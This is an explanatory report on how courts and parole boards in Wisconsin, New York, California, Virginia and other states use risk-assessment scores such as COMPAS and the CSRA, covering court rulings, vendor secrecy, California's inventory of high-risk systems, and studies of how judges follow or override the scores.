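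The court set conditions for using COMPAS, but Abrahamson wrote that its own lack of understanding of the tool had been "a significant problem." The justices had repeatedly asked the lawyers how it worked, and "few answers were available." Northpointe had asked to file a brief about the tool, but the court refused without explanation. "The court needed all the help it could get," she wrote. She acknowledged that the company had a financial interest in the tool's continued use, but thought the court could have taken that into account when reading the brief.

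### Paul Zilly's sentence

In an earlier Wisconsin case, a judge acknowledged that a risk score mattered to his sentence. Paul Zilly had stolen a push lawnmower and some tools. The prosecutor recommended a year in county jail followed by supervision, and Zilly's lawyer agreed to a plea deal. But COMPAS had rated Zilly high-risk for violent crime and medium-risk for reoffending in general. At the hearing in February 2013, Judge James Babler said the risk assessment was "about as bad as it could be," Angwin and colleagues report. He rejected the deal and imposed two years in state prison and three years of supervision.

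Zilly appealed, and a public defender called Tim Brennan, one of the creators of COMPAS, as a witness. Brennan testified that he had not designed it for sentencing and did not like the idea of a decision based on COMPAS alone. In November 2013 Babler reduced the prison term to 18 months, saying he would probably have given that sentence without COMPAS.

Judge Babler estimated that the score had added six months to the sentence. Murphy attributes the rejection of the whole plea deal to the score, but Babler's estimate suggests a smaller effect, since he would probably have exceeded the recommended year anyway. The estimate is uncertain because Babler made it months later, after hearing Brennan's criticisms.

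Under the rule later set in Loomis, Zilly's original sentence would have been improper because the score had made it harsher. Babler's own account was the clearest evidence of the score's effect. If he had said that the sentence would have been the same anyway, Zilly's case would have looked much like Loomis's. A test that depends on judges' later accounts is most likely to correct a sentence when the judge is candid about the score's influence.

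### The U.S. Supreme Court declines to hear Loomis

Loomis took his case to the U.S. Supreme Court. In its *Brief in Opposition* (2017), the Wisconsin Department of Justice framed the question as whether a judge violates due process by considering a risk assessment without basing the sentence on it. The department thus assumed that Horne had not based the sentence on the score, though whether he had was part of what made the case difficult.

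In March 2017 the justices asked for the federal government's views. The U.S. Solicitor General's *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae* advised them not to take the case. According to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *Solicitor General files amicus brief regarding COMPAS in Wisconsin v. Loomis* (2017), the government thought risk scores raised "novel constitutional questions" that might deserve attention in a future case. But it considered this case unsuitable, partly because Wisconsin had approved COMPAS only for narrow purposes and both the trial judge and the state Supreme Court had said the sentence would have been the same without it.

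The U.S. Supreme Court denied Loomis's petition on June 26, 2017, which left the Wisconsin ruling in place but did not endorse its reasoning. Horne's statement about the sentence had counted against Loomis in the state court and again in the government's advice. Other judges could make their own cases unsuitable for review by saying the same thing.

### Indiana and Kansas

The Indiana Supreme Court faced a similar question six years before Loomis, in *Anthony Malenchik v. State of Indiana* (2010). Malenchik, a 20-year-old, had pleaded guilty to receiving stolen property and admitted to being a habitual offender. He was sentenced to six years, with two suspended. His presentence report included a high score on the LSI-R (Level of Service Inventory-Revised), a questionnaire about criminal history, work, family, companions and other matters. The court held that such a score is neither an aggravating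 nor a mitigating circumstance and may not determine the length of a sentence. A judge may use it to help decide how the person serves the sentence, for example whether to suspend part of it or what treatment to order.

The court reasoned in part that some LSI-R answers are the probation officer's judgments, such as how much a person's situation needs to improve, and that a judge who hears the evidence may disagree. The rule also affects people with low scores. On the same day, in *J.S. v. State* (2010), the court considered the appeal of a man who complained that the trial judge had not treated his relatively low score as mitigating, according to the Indiana Office of Court Services' summary of the case. The court referred to its holding in *Malenchik*.

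Malenchik also shows that a transcript may not reveal how a judge used a score. The trial judge mentioned a "quite high" risk of reoffending and then the LSI-R, but the transcript lacked punctuation. The Indiana justices could not tell whether the judge meant that the tool had rated the risk as high or that it had identified problems that needed treatment. They still concluded that the sentence was "clearly based on factors apart from" the test results. Those factors included Malenchik's criminal history and dishonesty.

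In *State v Walls* (2017), the Kansas Court of Appeals considered how much of a risk assessment a defendant can see. John Keith Walls had pleaded no contest to making a criminal threat and received probation. Under state law, the judge could assign him to community corrections, rather than to the court's own probation officers, only if he scored at least moderate risk on the LSI-R. He scored high. Walls objected that he had no violent record and no drug or alcohol problem, and asked for the completed assessment. He received only the cover page, which showed numbers under general headings. The trial judge reasoned that the law gave him access to "diagnostic" reports, which only a medical provider could produce.

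The Kansas appeals court vacated Walls's sentence. It held that withholding the assessment had violated both state law and his right to due process, because he could not challenge information on which the judge had to rely. He was entitled to the questions, the answers and the points for each item. Loomis had seen questions and answers, but not how much each one counted. But the Kansas court excluded proprietary material from its order, noting that Walls had not asked for any. It also did not designate the opinion for publication, which limits the opinion's value as precedent.

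Kansas law made the score a condition for that kind of supervision, so the court knew the score had mattered. Where a score is advisory, as in Wisconsin, its influence is harder to prove, so a defendant may find the score harder to challenge.

### Do the written cautions change decisions?

Judges elsewhere have also objected to unexplained scores. *Assessing Risk* quotes a concurring opinion from the Iowa Court of Appeals in *State v. Guise*, in which the judge wrote that Iowa law does not let courts present "mere conclusions" without statistics to put them in context. Wisconsin's cautions supply some of that context, but they may not affect sentences. Loomis's presentence report already included a warning against using the scores to decide whether to imprison someone, and both the prosecutor and the judge still cited the scores.

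*Artificial Intelligence and Recidivism* (Loudermilk Bhatia, 2024), a student thesis on COMPAS in Wisconsin, found that risk levels may not correspond to sentence length and concluded that judges deviate from those levels. This is some evidence that judges don't automatically defer to the scores. But it doesn't show that the cautions work, because judges must also weigh the seriousness of the offense, and some may have ignored the scores without any warning. The thesis recommends that courts encourage judges to explain how they reach their decisions, which is close to what Abrahamson wanted.

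Max Planck Law's *Machine Advice with a Warning about Machine Limitations* reports a more direct test. The researchers asked 878 Americans with jury experience to decide on bail in a set of fifty past cases with known outcomes, with the help of machine predictions. The Wisconsin warnings changed people's estimates of the chance of reoffending and their confidence in those estimates, but not their bail decisions. Participants also got no better at identifying who would reoffend within two years. Wording the warnings more plainly made essentially no difference, and neither did telling participants that the predictions had low accuracy.

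The participants were laypeople deciding on bail, so trained judges might respond differently when sentencing. Still, the results suggest a warning can make people less sure of a prediction without changing what they do. Participants became clearly less likely to follow the advice only when strong graphical warnings were combined with feedback and rewards for correct answers. Even then, their decisions did not improve, because they rejected the advice more often when it was closer to the truth.

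## New York and California: tools owned by a vendor

New York's parole board also uses a version of COMPAS. In 2016 it cited a COMPAS score when it refused to release Glenn Rodríguez, who traced the score to an answer he said was wrong. His case shows what can happen under vendor dependence, when an agency relies on an outside developer for a tool's formula, software, maintenance or validation. Public ownership does not fully solve the problem, since prison staff in California have less power over scores from a tool that a public university developed than over COMPAS scores.

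### Glenn Rodríguez and question 19

Rebecca Wexler, a lawyer at the Legal Aid Society of New York City, describes Rodríguez's case in Washington Monthly's *Code of Silence* (2017). At sixteen, he took part in an armed robbery of a car dealership in which an employee died, and a court convicted him of second-degree murder. By July 2016, twenty-six years later, he had gone a decade without a disciplinary infraction, had spent more than four years training service dogs for wounded veterans, and had a job and a home waiting. The board refused him parole that month, citing his "high COMPAS risk score for prison misconduct" as one of its significant concerns.

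New York's version of COMPAS has two inputs on prison misconduct. One is the official disciplinary record. The other, question 19, asks the prison employee who fills in the form, "Does this person appear to have notable disciplinary issues?" Rodríguez could see that the employee had answered yes, and he knew that this did not fit his record. Neither he nor the parole board knew how much the answer counted, because Northpointe treated the weights and the formula as trade secrets.

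Rodríguez worked out the effect of question 19 by comparing his report with other prisoners'. One man's answers matched his except on that question. Another man had a "yes" changed to "no" on that question alone, and his score fell from 8 to 1 on a ten-point scale. Such comparisons can isolate a question's effect only when no other answer differs. Rodríguez had been in prison long enough to know men with similar backgrounds who would show him their results. Some who had been violent within the past two years had low misconduct scores because their evaluators had answered "no" to question 19.

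He complained in writing to a prison supervisor. In September 2016 the rehabilitation coordinator replied that the answer "should be changed" and that the original assessment should not go to his next hearing, but nobody produced a new one. He wrote to lawyers, including Wexler, and filed a formal complaint with the prison's grievance committee, but he went back to the board in January 2017 with the same score. In an op-ed reproduced in the AI Incident Database, Wexler writes that without the weights he could not explain how the error had affected his score.

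At the second hearing he told the commissioners that the score did not represent who he was. One of them pointed out that he had been sixteen at the time of the crime and was still young enough to rebuild his life, and the board granted parole.

The commissioners thus departed from a high score, but nobody with the power to correct it did so. Secrecy explains only part of that failure. It made the effect of the error hard to prove, but once the coordinator had agreed that the answer was wrong, the prison only had to change it and run the assessment again. Even a correct score might not have freed Rodríguez in July. In *Toward a Fairer Parole Process* (2021), Heller, Cherrell Green and colleagues reviewed transcripts of parole refusals and found that in 90 percent of them the board had relied at least partly on the original crime.

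### How dependence weakens answerability

When a tool's weights are secret, a prisoner can prove that an entry is wrong but not that it matters, so a busy official has an excuse to leave it alone. A published points table would let the prisoner show how much the error changed the score.

Secrecy also makes it hard for outsiders to find faults in the formula. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, argue that the long dispute over whether such tools are fair has distracted people from transparency, which is easier to achieve. They tried to reconstruct part of COMPAS from its scores and found that age did not seem to affect the result in the way its creator had described. *Transparency and Simplicity in Criminal Risk Assessment*, a commentary on their article, calls the work "methodical statistical detective work." Only the company could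 confirm their inference, whereas anyone could see how the U.S. Parole Commission's table treated age.

An agency that cannot inspect a formula can still test it by comparing scores with later arrests. That takes money and several years of records, and agencies that skip it have to rely on research done elsewhere, including by the seller. The seller may also supply the standard for judging the results. In *An Algorithmic Assessment of Parole Decisions*, Laqueur and Copus (2022) quote Northpointe's account of the consensus among researchers, in which an AUC of 0.65 to 0.69 is "fair" and 0.70 to 0.75 is "good."

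A government may also need the seller to defend the product in court. Wexler describes the Pennsylvania murder trial of Michael Robinson, whose lawyers wanted to examine the code of TrueAllele, a program that had matched his DNA to a bandanna found near the scene. The judge refused, partly because the developer, Mark Perlin, might then decline to testify, "thereby seriously handicapping the Commonwealth's case." The prosecution's dependence on Perlin as its expert gave him leverage over what the defense could see, though the jury acquitted Robinson.

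Contracts can also require the agency to keep information about a tool secret. Police departments that used the Stingray, a device that imitates a cell phone tower, signed agreements to conceal how it worked and that they had it. TRAILS's *When Government Rules by Software, Citizens Are Left in the Dark* describes a foundation that at first required governments using its tool to keep it confidential, to stop others from copying it without permission. The researchers Goodman and Brauneis asked 11 police departments about PredPol, a commercial program that predicts where crime will occur. Three replied, and none revealed the algorithm. These examples come from other parts of criminal justice, so they show what vendors can demand but not what New York agreed to for COMPAS.

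Leaving a vendor is also costly, because the agency has to retrain staff, either reassess people or keep old and new scores that it cannot compare, and sometimes rewrite its regulations. California's governor cited broadly similar costs in 2024, when he vetoed a bill that would have barred agencies from buying automated decision systems until the state had set purchasing standards. According to the California Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 1248* (2026), an analysis of a later bill, he warned of "implementation delays and higher expenses for critical projects." The longer an agency has used a tool, the more such costs discourage it from acting on evidence that the tool is poor.

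When a prisoner asks for an explanation of a risk score, the official may know only the score and the answers entered into the tool. In that case, the official can correct an answer or disagree with the score, but cannot explain how the tool calculated the score from the answers.

### Do vendors need secrecy?

The usual defense of trade secrecy is that companies will not invest in new tools, or sell them to governments, if rivals can copy them. Perlin told courts that disclosing TrueAllele's code would let others learn the secrets that keep his company solvent. Washington Monthly gives some evidence against this defense. STRmix, TrueAllele's main competitor, claimed 54 percent of the American market even though defendants could examine its code under a protective order, which forbids them to use or share it for other purposes. Its developer credited the company's success to training and support.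 HunchLab, a competitor of PredPol, used only open-source code.

These companies chose openness, perhaps because their formulas were not their main asset, so their success does not prove that every vendor could be open and still succeed. Protective orders can also fail, especially in a small industry where the defense's expert may work for a competitor. But neither objection defeats Wexler's main point that a formula can be kept from competitors without being kept from the person whose liberty is at stake. In her law review article *Life, Liberty, and Trade Secrets*, she argues that courts should not recognize a special privilege for trade secrets in criminal cases.

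Wexler urged state legislatures to act if the U.S. Supreme Court did not take up Loomis's case. In 2019 Idaho passed a statute on pretrial risk tools. Under it, the public may inspect the records used to build and validate a tool, defendants may see the calculations behind their own scores, and developers and users may not invoke trade secrecy to block discovery of the records. The statute would not help someone in Rodríguez's position, because it does not cover parole. Disclosure also does not ensure that anyone checks the software, as the Dutch probation service showed when it installed a published formula incorrectly.

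In January 2017, the month of Rodríguez's second hearing, Northpointe and two other justice software companies combined under a new name, according to equivant's *Continuing The Success*. The complaint about COMPAS stayed the same. Fordham Law News (2023) reports that Martha Rayner, a Fordham law professor, criticized the New York board's continued use of COMPAS and the lack of transparency around it.

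### How well did the New York board judge risk?

Laqueur and Copus studied how the board itself judged risk, using its decisions from 2012 to 2015, when the release rate was just under 20 percent. In 2011 the legislature had told the board to focus on rehabilitation and the risk of reoffending, and the board had adopted COMPAS in response. Their results therefore describe a board with an advisory score rather than one working unaided.

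The researchers matched hearing records with state arrest records and trained a machine-learning model on 4,168 Black, Hispanic and white men whom the board had released. The model used 91 facts, such as age, sentence length and arrest history, to predict whether a man would be arrested for any offense within three years, and whether he would be arrested for a violent felony. To test the model, they predicted each man's outcomes with a version that had not been trained on his case. The AUC was 0.79 for any arrest and 0.72 for a violent felony arrest.

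The men the board released and the men it refused had similar predicted risks, and the board's selection lowered the arrest rate only slightly. The model predicts that 35 percent would have been arrested within three years if the board had released everyone, while 31 percent of the men it did release were arrested in that time. For violent felonies, the figures are 8 and 6.9 percent.

The model was trained only on men the board had released, so it may underestimate the risk of men refused because of something alarming in the interview that the records do not show. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. Laqueur and Copus checked for it with 6,784 men whom the board had refused and who left prison when their sentences ran out. The model was about right for arrests in general, but it predicted that 9 percent would be arrested for a violent felony, and 11.7 percent were. They also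 checked men released in 2017, when the board had become more lenient. The model predicted that 15 percent would be arrested within a year, and 17.6 percent were.

So the commissioners may have seen some signs of danger that the model missed. To allow for this, Laqueur and Copus recalculated their results assuming that men refused parole were up to twice as risky as predicted.

| Outcome for 2015 | Actual | If the predictions are right | If refused men were twice as risky |
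|---|---|---|---|
| Any arrest, same number released | 33% | 10% | 17% |
| Violent felony arrest, same number released | 6% | 2% | 3% |
| Share released, with no rise in arrest rates | 20% | 80% | 49% |

The first two rows show what would happen if the board released the same number of men but chose those with the lowest predicted risk of violence. The arrest rate in the third row is the rate among men released, so releasing more men would still lead to more arrests during those three years. If the board released 20 of 100 applicants at a 33 percent arrest rate, about 7 would be arrested, compared with about 16 if it released 49 at the same rate. Someone would have to decide whether having 29 more men out of prison justified the additional arrests. Laqueur and Copus also estimate that the board could have eliminated racial disparities in release while achieving almost the same gains.

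The study doesn't show whether the commissioners misjudged risk or cared more about something else. Only about 1 percent of men released after a conviction for second-degree murder, Rodríguez's offense, were later arrested for a violent offense, compared with almost 12 percent for third-degree burglary. A board that denies parole to people convicted of murder may be punishing the crime further or protecting itself from blame. If it thinks the crime deserves more time, it isn't misjudging risk, and New York law lets it consider other aims.

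Heller and colleagues found that commissioners also refused parole to people whom COMPAS had rated low-risk. This finding and Rodríguez's case raise the possibility that a high score hurts an applicant more than a low score helps. The evidence is thin because the study's sample contained only refusals, so it cannot show how often a low score led to release. Commissioners also had little time to examine scores closely, since their caseloads at times exceeded 1,000 each and panels sometimes had two members instead of three.

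### California's empty inventory

A 2023 California law requires the state's technology department to list every high-risk automated decision system that state agencies use or plan to use. The definition covers systems that "assist or replace human discretionary decisions" with serious effects on people, including in criminal justice. Human sign-off does not exempt a tool. The department's *Frequently Asked Questions* classifies a system that ranks job applicants as high-risk even though an employee decides whom to reject, because the employee relies on the ranking.

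Yet in the first inventory, none of the 198 agencies that replied (out of 204) reported a high-risk system, according to the California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System* (2025). Those agencies included the corrections department and the Board of Parole Hearings. CalMatters (2025) pointed out that the corrections department assigns recidivism scores to the vast majority of prisoners.

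The state's chief technology officer, Jonathan Porat, told CalMatters that interpreting the law was up to the agencies and that his department knew only what they reported. His department advised agencies that needed help interpreting it to contact their own lawyers. Agencies therefore decided for themselves whether they had anything to report. Neither the inventory nor CalMatters gives the corrections department's reason for reporting nothing, so it is unclear whether officials thought that human sign-off made their tools exempt.

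The second inventory, published in June 2026, listed six systems in use. Three belong to the corrections department, two to California State University and one to the unemployment agency. Some were years old. KPBS's *California admits using high-risk AI* reports that the technology department attributed the higher count to closer questioning, including meetings with agencies about their systems.

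Agencies gave reasons for withdrawing seven other systems they had first reported as high-risk. Most said the system did not materially affect any individual or did not produce a simple output such as a score. The transportation department, for example, said its traffic tool informed broad research rather than decisions about individuals. These are reasonable grounds under the law. But in one of its screening questions, the technology department asked whether a system's output led to an immediate decision or fed into a "more comprehensive review process." An agency could infer that human review keeps a tool from being high-risk, but the statute contains no such rule. The inventory also leaves out the courts, so it cannot show which scores California judges see at sentencing.

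### COMPAS and the public alternative

California's corrections department uses COMPAS alongside the California Static Risk Assessment (CSRA), developed by the University of California, Irvine. The following comparison comes from the California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System Inventory* (2026).

| | COMPAS | CSRA |
|---|---|---|
| Main information | A 74-question interview and the criminal record | Age, gender and the criminal record |
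| Result | Levels of need, such as for substance abuse treatment | A risk score from 1 to 5 |
| Decisions informed | Rehabilitation plans and referrals to programs | Priority for education and job training, eligibility for reentry programs, parole supervision |
| Can prison staff change the result? | Yes | No, if a computer calculated it |

The inventory describes COMPAS as a needs assessment and the CSRA as the primary risk predictor, although it also says COMPAS identifies "High Risk" people for closer supervision on parole. It does not list the parole board's release hearings as a use of either tool.

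A CSRA score of 5 bars a person from the state's community reentry programs and puts them under "High Control" supervision on parole. The score is binding for these purposes. Staff who use it are taught "where to retrieve the score," and only selected employees learn to calculate one by hand. Anyone who disputes an automated score has to appeal to the county that reported the criminal history. The county may be able to remove a duplicated conviction, but it cannot change how heavily the formula weighs a real one or whether a 5 bars someone from a program.

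A counselor who thinks an old crime has pushed a COMPAS score too high can override it. Staff in California therefore have more discretion over scores from the vendor's secret formula than over scores from the university's. That difference comes from the state's rules rather than from who owns the tool, so the state could change it without buying or building a new tool.

Who owns a tool affects how an agency can test it. Before updating the CSRA software, the corrections department and the university each run the algorithm and compare results, which can catch a programming mistake before it affects anyone. An agency that does not have the formula cannot do this without the vendor. For COMPAS, the department occasionally commissions independent validation studies, which can show that predictions are poor but not necessarily why.

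The department also treats the CSRA as a "second opinion" on COMPAS, to avoid relying on a single "black box." This is a weak safeguard because the tools mostly measure different things, and a false entry in the criminal record, which both use, could distort both.

A wrong CSRA score can also affect a person long after release. Another corrections system combines the score with the seriousness of a parole violation to recommend a sanction. It also uses the score, along with facts such as housing and employment, to recommend whether to end someone's parole. Supervision level is a separate item in that second calculation, so a score of 5 appears to count twice, once directly and once through the "High Control" label. Parole agents may override both recommendations but must give reasons. Managers monitor sanction overrides partly to check "adherence to the tool."

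### Senate Bill 1248

In February 2026 Senator Christopher Cabaldon introduced Senate Bill 1248, which would have barred agencies in parts of California's government from denying someone a service solely because of an automated output. A human would have had to review any output that pointed toward a denial. Agencies would also have had to check outputs for accuracy and monitor their systems for bias.

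The bill's definition of services covered benefits, assistance and professional licenses. It included vocational and educational services, so the bill might have applied to some of the prison programs for which the CSRA sets priorities, but it did not mention parole. The California Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee noted that the bill named no agency to enforce it and asked what would count as adequate review.

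Public employees' unions opposed the bill, partly because they thought its human review was too weak. They objected that it set no clear standard for reviewers and covered only adverse decisions. They wanted workers to be "in command" of the tools rather than merely "in the loop." They also warned that employees could have to answer for systems they "did not design nor procure and cannot meaningfully audit." Elish makes much the same point about human operators who take the blame for machines.

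Two Senate committees approved the bill, by votes of 13 to 0 and 9 to 0. LegiScan's *CA SB1248* (2026) records that the Appropriations Committee then held it on May 14, which ended its progress. The state published its list of six high-risk systems a month later.

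## Virginia and Pennsylvania: what decision-makers did with advisory scores

Nobody could say for certain how much one score had mattered to Loomis's sentence or to Rodríguez's first parole refusal. Researchers can answer that kind of question better with large sets of records, because they can compare similar people who received different recommendations, or decisions from before and after a court began to use a tool. They have done this for the advisory scores given to judges in Virginia and to the parole board in Pennsylvania. Pennsylvania judges have also explained in interviews why they ignore a newer sentencing tool, which is also advisory.

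### Virginia's tool for drug and property crimes

In 1994 Virginia abolished parole and lengthened sentences for violent crimes. To free up prison beds, the legislature set a goal of keeping a quarter of nonviolent offenders out of jail or prison and told a new sentencing commission to build a risk tool to help meet it. The commission studied 1,500 people convicted of nonviolent crimes and looked for factors associated with a new felony conviction within three years. After a pilot in six judicial circuits, Virginia adopted a revised version of the tool statewide in July 2002.

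Virginia officials score only people who are convicted of drug, larceny or fraud offenses, have no violent convictions, and face a guidelines recommendation of jail (up to 12 months) or prison (longer than 12 months). The 2002 version of the score counted the type of offense, criminal record, age, gender, employment and marital status. Being under 30 added 13 points, four more than having served five or more earlier jail or prison terms.

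A prosecutor or probation officer fills in the worksheets and, if the total is below the cut-off, ticks a box on the cover sheet labeled "Recommended for Alternative Punishment." The alternative can be probation or a shorter term in jail for someone facing prison, and is probation or another penalty outside jail for someone facing jail. The score itself is on a page after the cover sheet, and the judge sees it without any percentage.

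Virginia judges must give written reasons when they depart from the sentencing guidelines. Garrett and Monahan (2020) explain in *Judging Risk* that refusing a recommended alternative does not count as a departure, so judges need not explain it. Defendants cannot appeal on the ground that the judge failed to follow the guidelines. When Garrett and Monahan asked the commission for its training materials on the tool, they received two slides from a 26-slide presentation for new judges.

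### Sentences on either side of the cut-off

Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, conclude that judges changed their sentencing in response to the tool after Virginia adopted it, but that this brought no detectable improvement in public safety or fall in incarceration. Their working paper of the same title (2019) gives more detail on the methods, and their *Online Appendix* (2023) contains later estimates.

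To isolate the effect of the recommendation, the study compared people who scored just below the cut-off with people who scored just above it. People one point either side of the cut-off are much alike, but only the lower scorers get the recommendation. The two groups were similar in age, race, gender, recent convictions and recommended sentence, so there was no sign that officials were adjusting scores to push people under the cut-off.

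In the working paper, people just below the cut-off were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison than people just above it, and their sentences were about 23 percent shorter. In the appendix, the difference is almost two months, compared with an average sentence of about 11 months. This comparison is much better evidence of a score's influence than a judge's later statement that the sentence would have been the same without it.

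Judges still used their discretion heavily. They imposed an alternative on only 44 percent of the people for whom the tool recommended one, and on 16 percent of those for whom it did not.

"Judges" is partly shorthand here. Juries set the sentence in about 2 percent of Virginia's felony convictions, and about 10 percent follow a trial before a judge alone. The rest are guilty pleas, and in many of them the prosecutor and the defense negotiated the terms. Both sides can see the worksheets while they bargain. The judge has to approve the result, but the score may have influenced a prosecutor, whose name is not on the sentence, rather than the judge.

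### Why incarceration did not fall

Since a tick could only recommend leniency, one might expect it to reduce the number of people incarcerated. To test this, Stevenson and Doleac compared sentences in the two years before July 2002 with those in the two years after. They used defendants the tool did not cover, such as people convicted of assault or burglary, as a comparison group to account for other changes in sentencing. The study covered about 64,700 felony cases, of which some 24,000 were eligible for the tool.

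Before adoption, 79 percent of eligible defendants went to jail or prison. The appendix estimates that the tool raised this share by 1 percentage point and lengthened sentences by about 4 percent. The share of people with a new felony conviction within three years rose by an estimated 0.8 percentage points, from a base of 19 percent. None of these changes is clearly distinguishable from zero, but the estimates nearly rule out the large fall in incarceration that the legislature wanted.

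The cut-off result and the overall result are consistent if judges treated a missing tick as a sign of higher risk. Suppose 80 of 100 eligible defendants would have gone to jail or prison without the tool. If the tick spares three low-risk people and its absence leads judges to lock up three others, the total is still 80. The working paper reports this pattern across the range of scores, with sentences falling by about 7 percent for the fifth of defendants with the lowest predicted scores and rising by about 10 percent for the fifth with the highest.

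The legislature had authorized a tool meant only to reduce punishment, but some defendants received longer sentences because of it. Judges did not have to explain those sentences because they fell within the guidelines. Researchers found the effect only by analyzing thousands of cases together.

Reoffending did not fall, although it should have if judges were locking up riskier people than before. One reason is that the tool predicts poorly. Its AUC was 0.579, not far above the 0.5 expected from random scores. Stevenson and Doleac built a machine-learning alternative that used more information, including race, but its AUC was only 0.591. They consider Virginia's tool sound by that standard, and suggest that prediction is hard here because everyone scored has a fairly similar, nonviolent record.

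The reshuffling was also small. In the example above, suppose the three people spared each have a 15 percent chance of a new conviction and the three locked up instead each have a 35 percent chance. Even if those three stayed locked up for the full three years, the swap would prevent only 0.6 convictions per 100 defendants. A change that small is hard to detect even with tens of thousands of cases.

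### Leniency for the young, severity for Black defendants

Judges also departed from the scores for reasons that had little to do with prediction. In the appendix, the strongest pattern is by age, with defendants under 23 receiving sentences about 23 percent shorter than those of older defendants with the same risk score, recommended sentence and judge. Women also received shorter sentences, by about 12 percent.

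Young people reoffend more, which is why the tool gives them so many points. But courts have long treated youth as a reason for mercy, on the view that young people are more impulsive, less to blame and likely to grow out of crime. Stevenson and Doleac therefore doubt that judges who spared young defendants were simply misjudging their risk. The judges were pursuing a different aim, which a risk score cannot represent. Their leniency offset only part of the tool's effect, though. In the working paper, Stevenson and Doleac estimate that the tool's adoption made defendants under 23 about 4 percentage points more likely to be incarcerated, relative to older defendants.

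Judges used the same discretion less defensibly when it came to race. Black defendants received sentences about 12 percent longer than those of other defendants with the same risk score, recommended sentence and judge. The gap hardly changed after also controlling for the machine-learning prediction, which used race as a factor. Differences in recorded risk therefore do not explain the gap, although judges may have seen something in individual cases that the records leave out.

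The tool was 11 percentage points more likely to rate white defendants low-risk than Black defendants with the same recommended sentence, largely because of differences in earlier incarceration, employment, gender and marital status. Even so, the working paper found no evidence that the racial gap in sentences widened statewide after 2002, though it could not rule out an increase of up to 12 percent in the relative length of Black defendants' sentences. Among the judges who responded most strongly to the cut-off, Black defendants' sentences rose by about 17 percent relative to white defendants', but this result is weaker evidence than the statewide estimate because it comes from an exploratory analysis of part of the sample.

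An override rate would count both a judge's leniency toward a 20-year-old and the same judge's severity toward a Black defendant as overrides. An inspector would need to know the defendants' race to tell the two apart, but Virginia's worksheets did not record it.

### What if judges had always followed the tool?

Stevenson and Doleac also simulated strict adherence. If every low-risk defendant had served no time, and judges had sentenced everyone else as they actually did, incarceration among eligible defendants would have fallen by about 19 percentage points. If low-risk people facing prison had received 12 months in jail instead, it would have fallen by about 7 points.

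The benefit disappears when the simulation also removes judges' discretion over higher-risk defendants. In one version, each higher-risk defendant gets the average sentence for people with the same score and recommended sentence, and low-risk people facing prison again get 12 months in jail. Incarceration then rises by almost 5 percentage points, because many people whom judges had spared incarceration would serve time. The harm would fall mainly on the young. In the working paper's version of strict adherence, defendants under 23 become 15 percentage points more likely to be incarcerated relative to older defendants, almost four times the increase that actually occurred.

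Dyevre and Shahvaroughi add that the simulation implies slightly more reoffending, because more low-risk people would be free. They treat the figure as tentative because of the selective labels problem. Stevenson and Doleac could not observe whether jailed people would have reoffended if released, so they had to assume the same rate as for released people with the same score.

Judges' discretion therefore protected young defendants from a formula that raised their risk scores for being young, but it also prevented much of the reduction in incarceration that the tool was meant to achieve. The legislature wanted fewer nonviolent people behind bars. A judge who refuses a low-risk defendant an alternative to incarceration defeats that purpose in that case, while one who spares a high-scoring 20-year-old overrules only the tool's ranking.

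Scores can also influence judges by letting them shift some of the blame for decisions they still control. Virginia's separate tool for sex offenses allows longer sentences for people with high scores and never recommends shorter ones. Yet Stevenson and Doleac (2023), in *The Counterintuitive Consequences of Sex Offender Risk Assessments at Sentencing*, found that after the state adopted it, sentences fell for rape and rose for sexual assault. Several judges had told the researchers that a low score makes leniency safer, because they can point to it if the person reoffends.

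### Virginia judges explain themselves

Fourteen years after statewide adoption, judges were following the recommendation about as often as before. Garrett and Monahan obtained the commission's records for fiscal year 2016. By then, a revised version of the tool no longer counted employment or marital status.

| Tool's result | Alternative imposed | Alternative not imposed | Share given an alternative |
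|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 1,433 | 1,963 | 42% |
| Higher risk | 941 | 3,079 | 23% |

Judges departed from the tool in 2,904 of 7,416 cases, an override rate of 39 percent, counting both low-risk people who were refused an alternative and higher-risk people who received one. The 19-point gap between the two rows overstates the tool's influence, because people with low scores usually have lighter records and might have received milder sentences anyway. An alternative could also still mean incarceration, since almost half of the low-risk people who received one were diverted from prison to jail.

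Judges varied widely around the average. One gave alternatives to 7 percent of low-risk defendants and another to 85 percent. For higher-risk defendants, the range was zero to 60 percent. Differences in cases or local services may explain some of this variation, but a low-risk defendant's chance of an alternative depended heavily on the court.

Of the state's 161 circuit judges, 85 answered Garrett and Monahan's survey, including the judge who compared the worksheets to consulting psychics. Most were less hostile. Eight in ten thought the risk of a new crime should count when sentencing drug and property offenders. About half said they always or almost always considered the tool's result, and another third said they usually did. About half said they gave the tool and their own experience equal weight in judging risk, while a third said they relied mainly on experience.

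Many judges blamed a lack of treatment programs and other alternatives to jail. Seven in ten called the options in their area less than adequate, and three-quarters said that having more would change their sentencing. One judge reported a 13-week wait for a first mental health interview. Garrett and Monahan also found that judges imposed more non-jail alternatives in districts with more mental health and drug treatment, which suggests that these answers were not just excuses. A judge who agrees that someone is low-risk but has no program to offer is not overriding the score. Whoever funds treatment is responsible in those cases, though the judge's signature makes the sentence look like a decision about the defendant.

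Requiring written reasons would help separate these cases. Six in ten judges thought having to explain a refusal in writing would lead to more alternatives, but two-thirds opposed the idea, and several complained about the extra paperwork. Someone would also have to read the reasons. When Kentucky required judges to explain why they imposed cash bail, some wrote only "flight risk" or "danger."

### The Tulane study

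A later study appears to contradict Stevenson and Doleac. Yi-Jen Ho, a management researcher, examined more than 50,000 drug, fraud and larceny convictions in Virginia. According to Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* (2024), the tool's recommendations made low-risk offenders 16 percent more likely to avoid incarceration for drug crimes, 11 percent for fraud and 6 percent for larceny. Their jail terms were nearly a month shorter on average. Ho concluded that following the tool reduces both incarceration and reoffending.

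Ho's results on incarceration are compatible with Stevenson and Doleac's. Ho's figures describe low-risk people who received a recommendation, and Stevenson and Doleac also found that such people got shorter sentences. Their estimate of no overall change covers everyone eligible for the tool, including people above the cut-off, who were treated more harshly. A study that looks only at defendants who received a recommendation will miss this harsher treatment.

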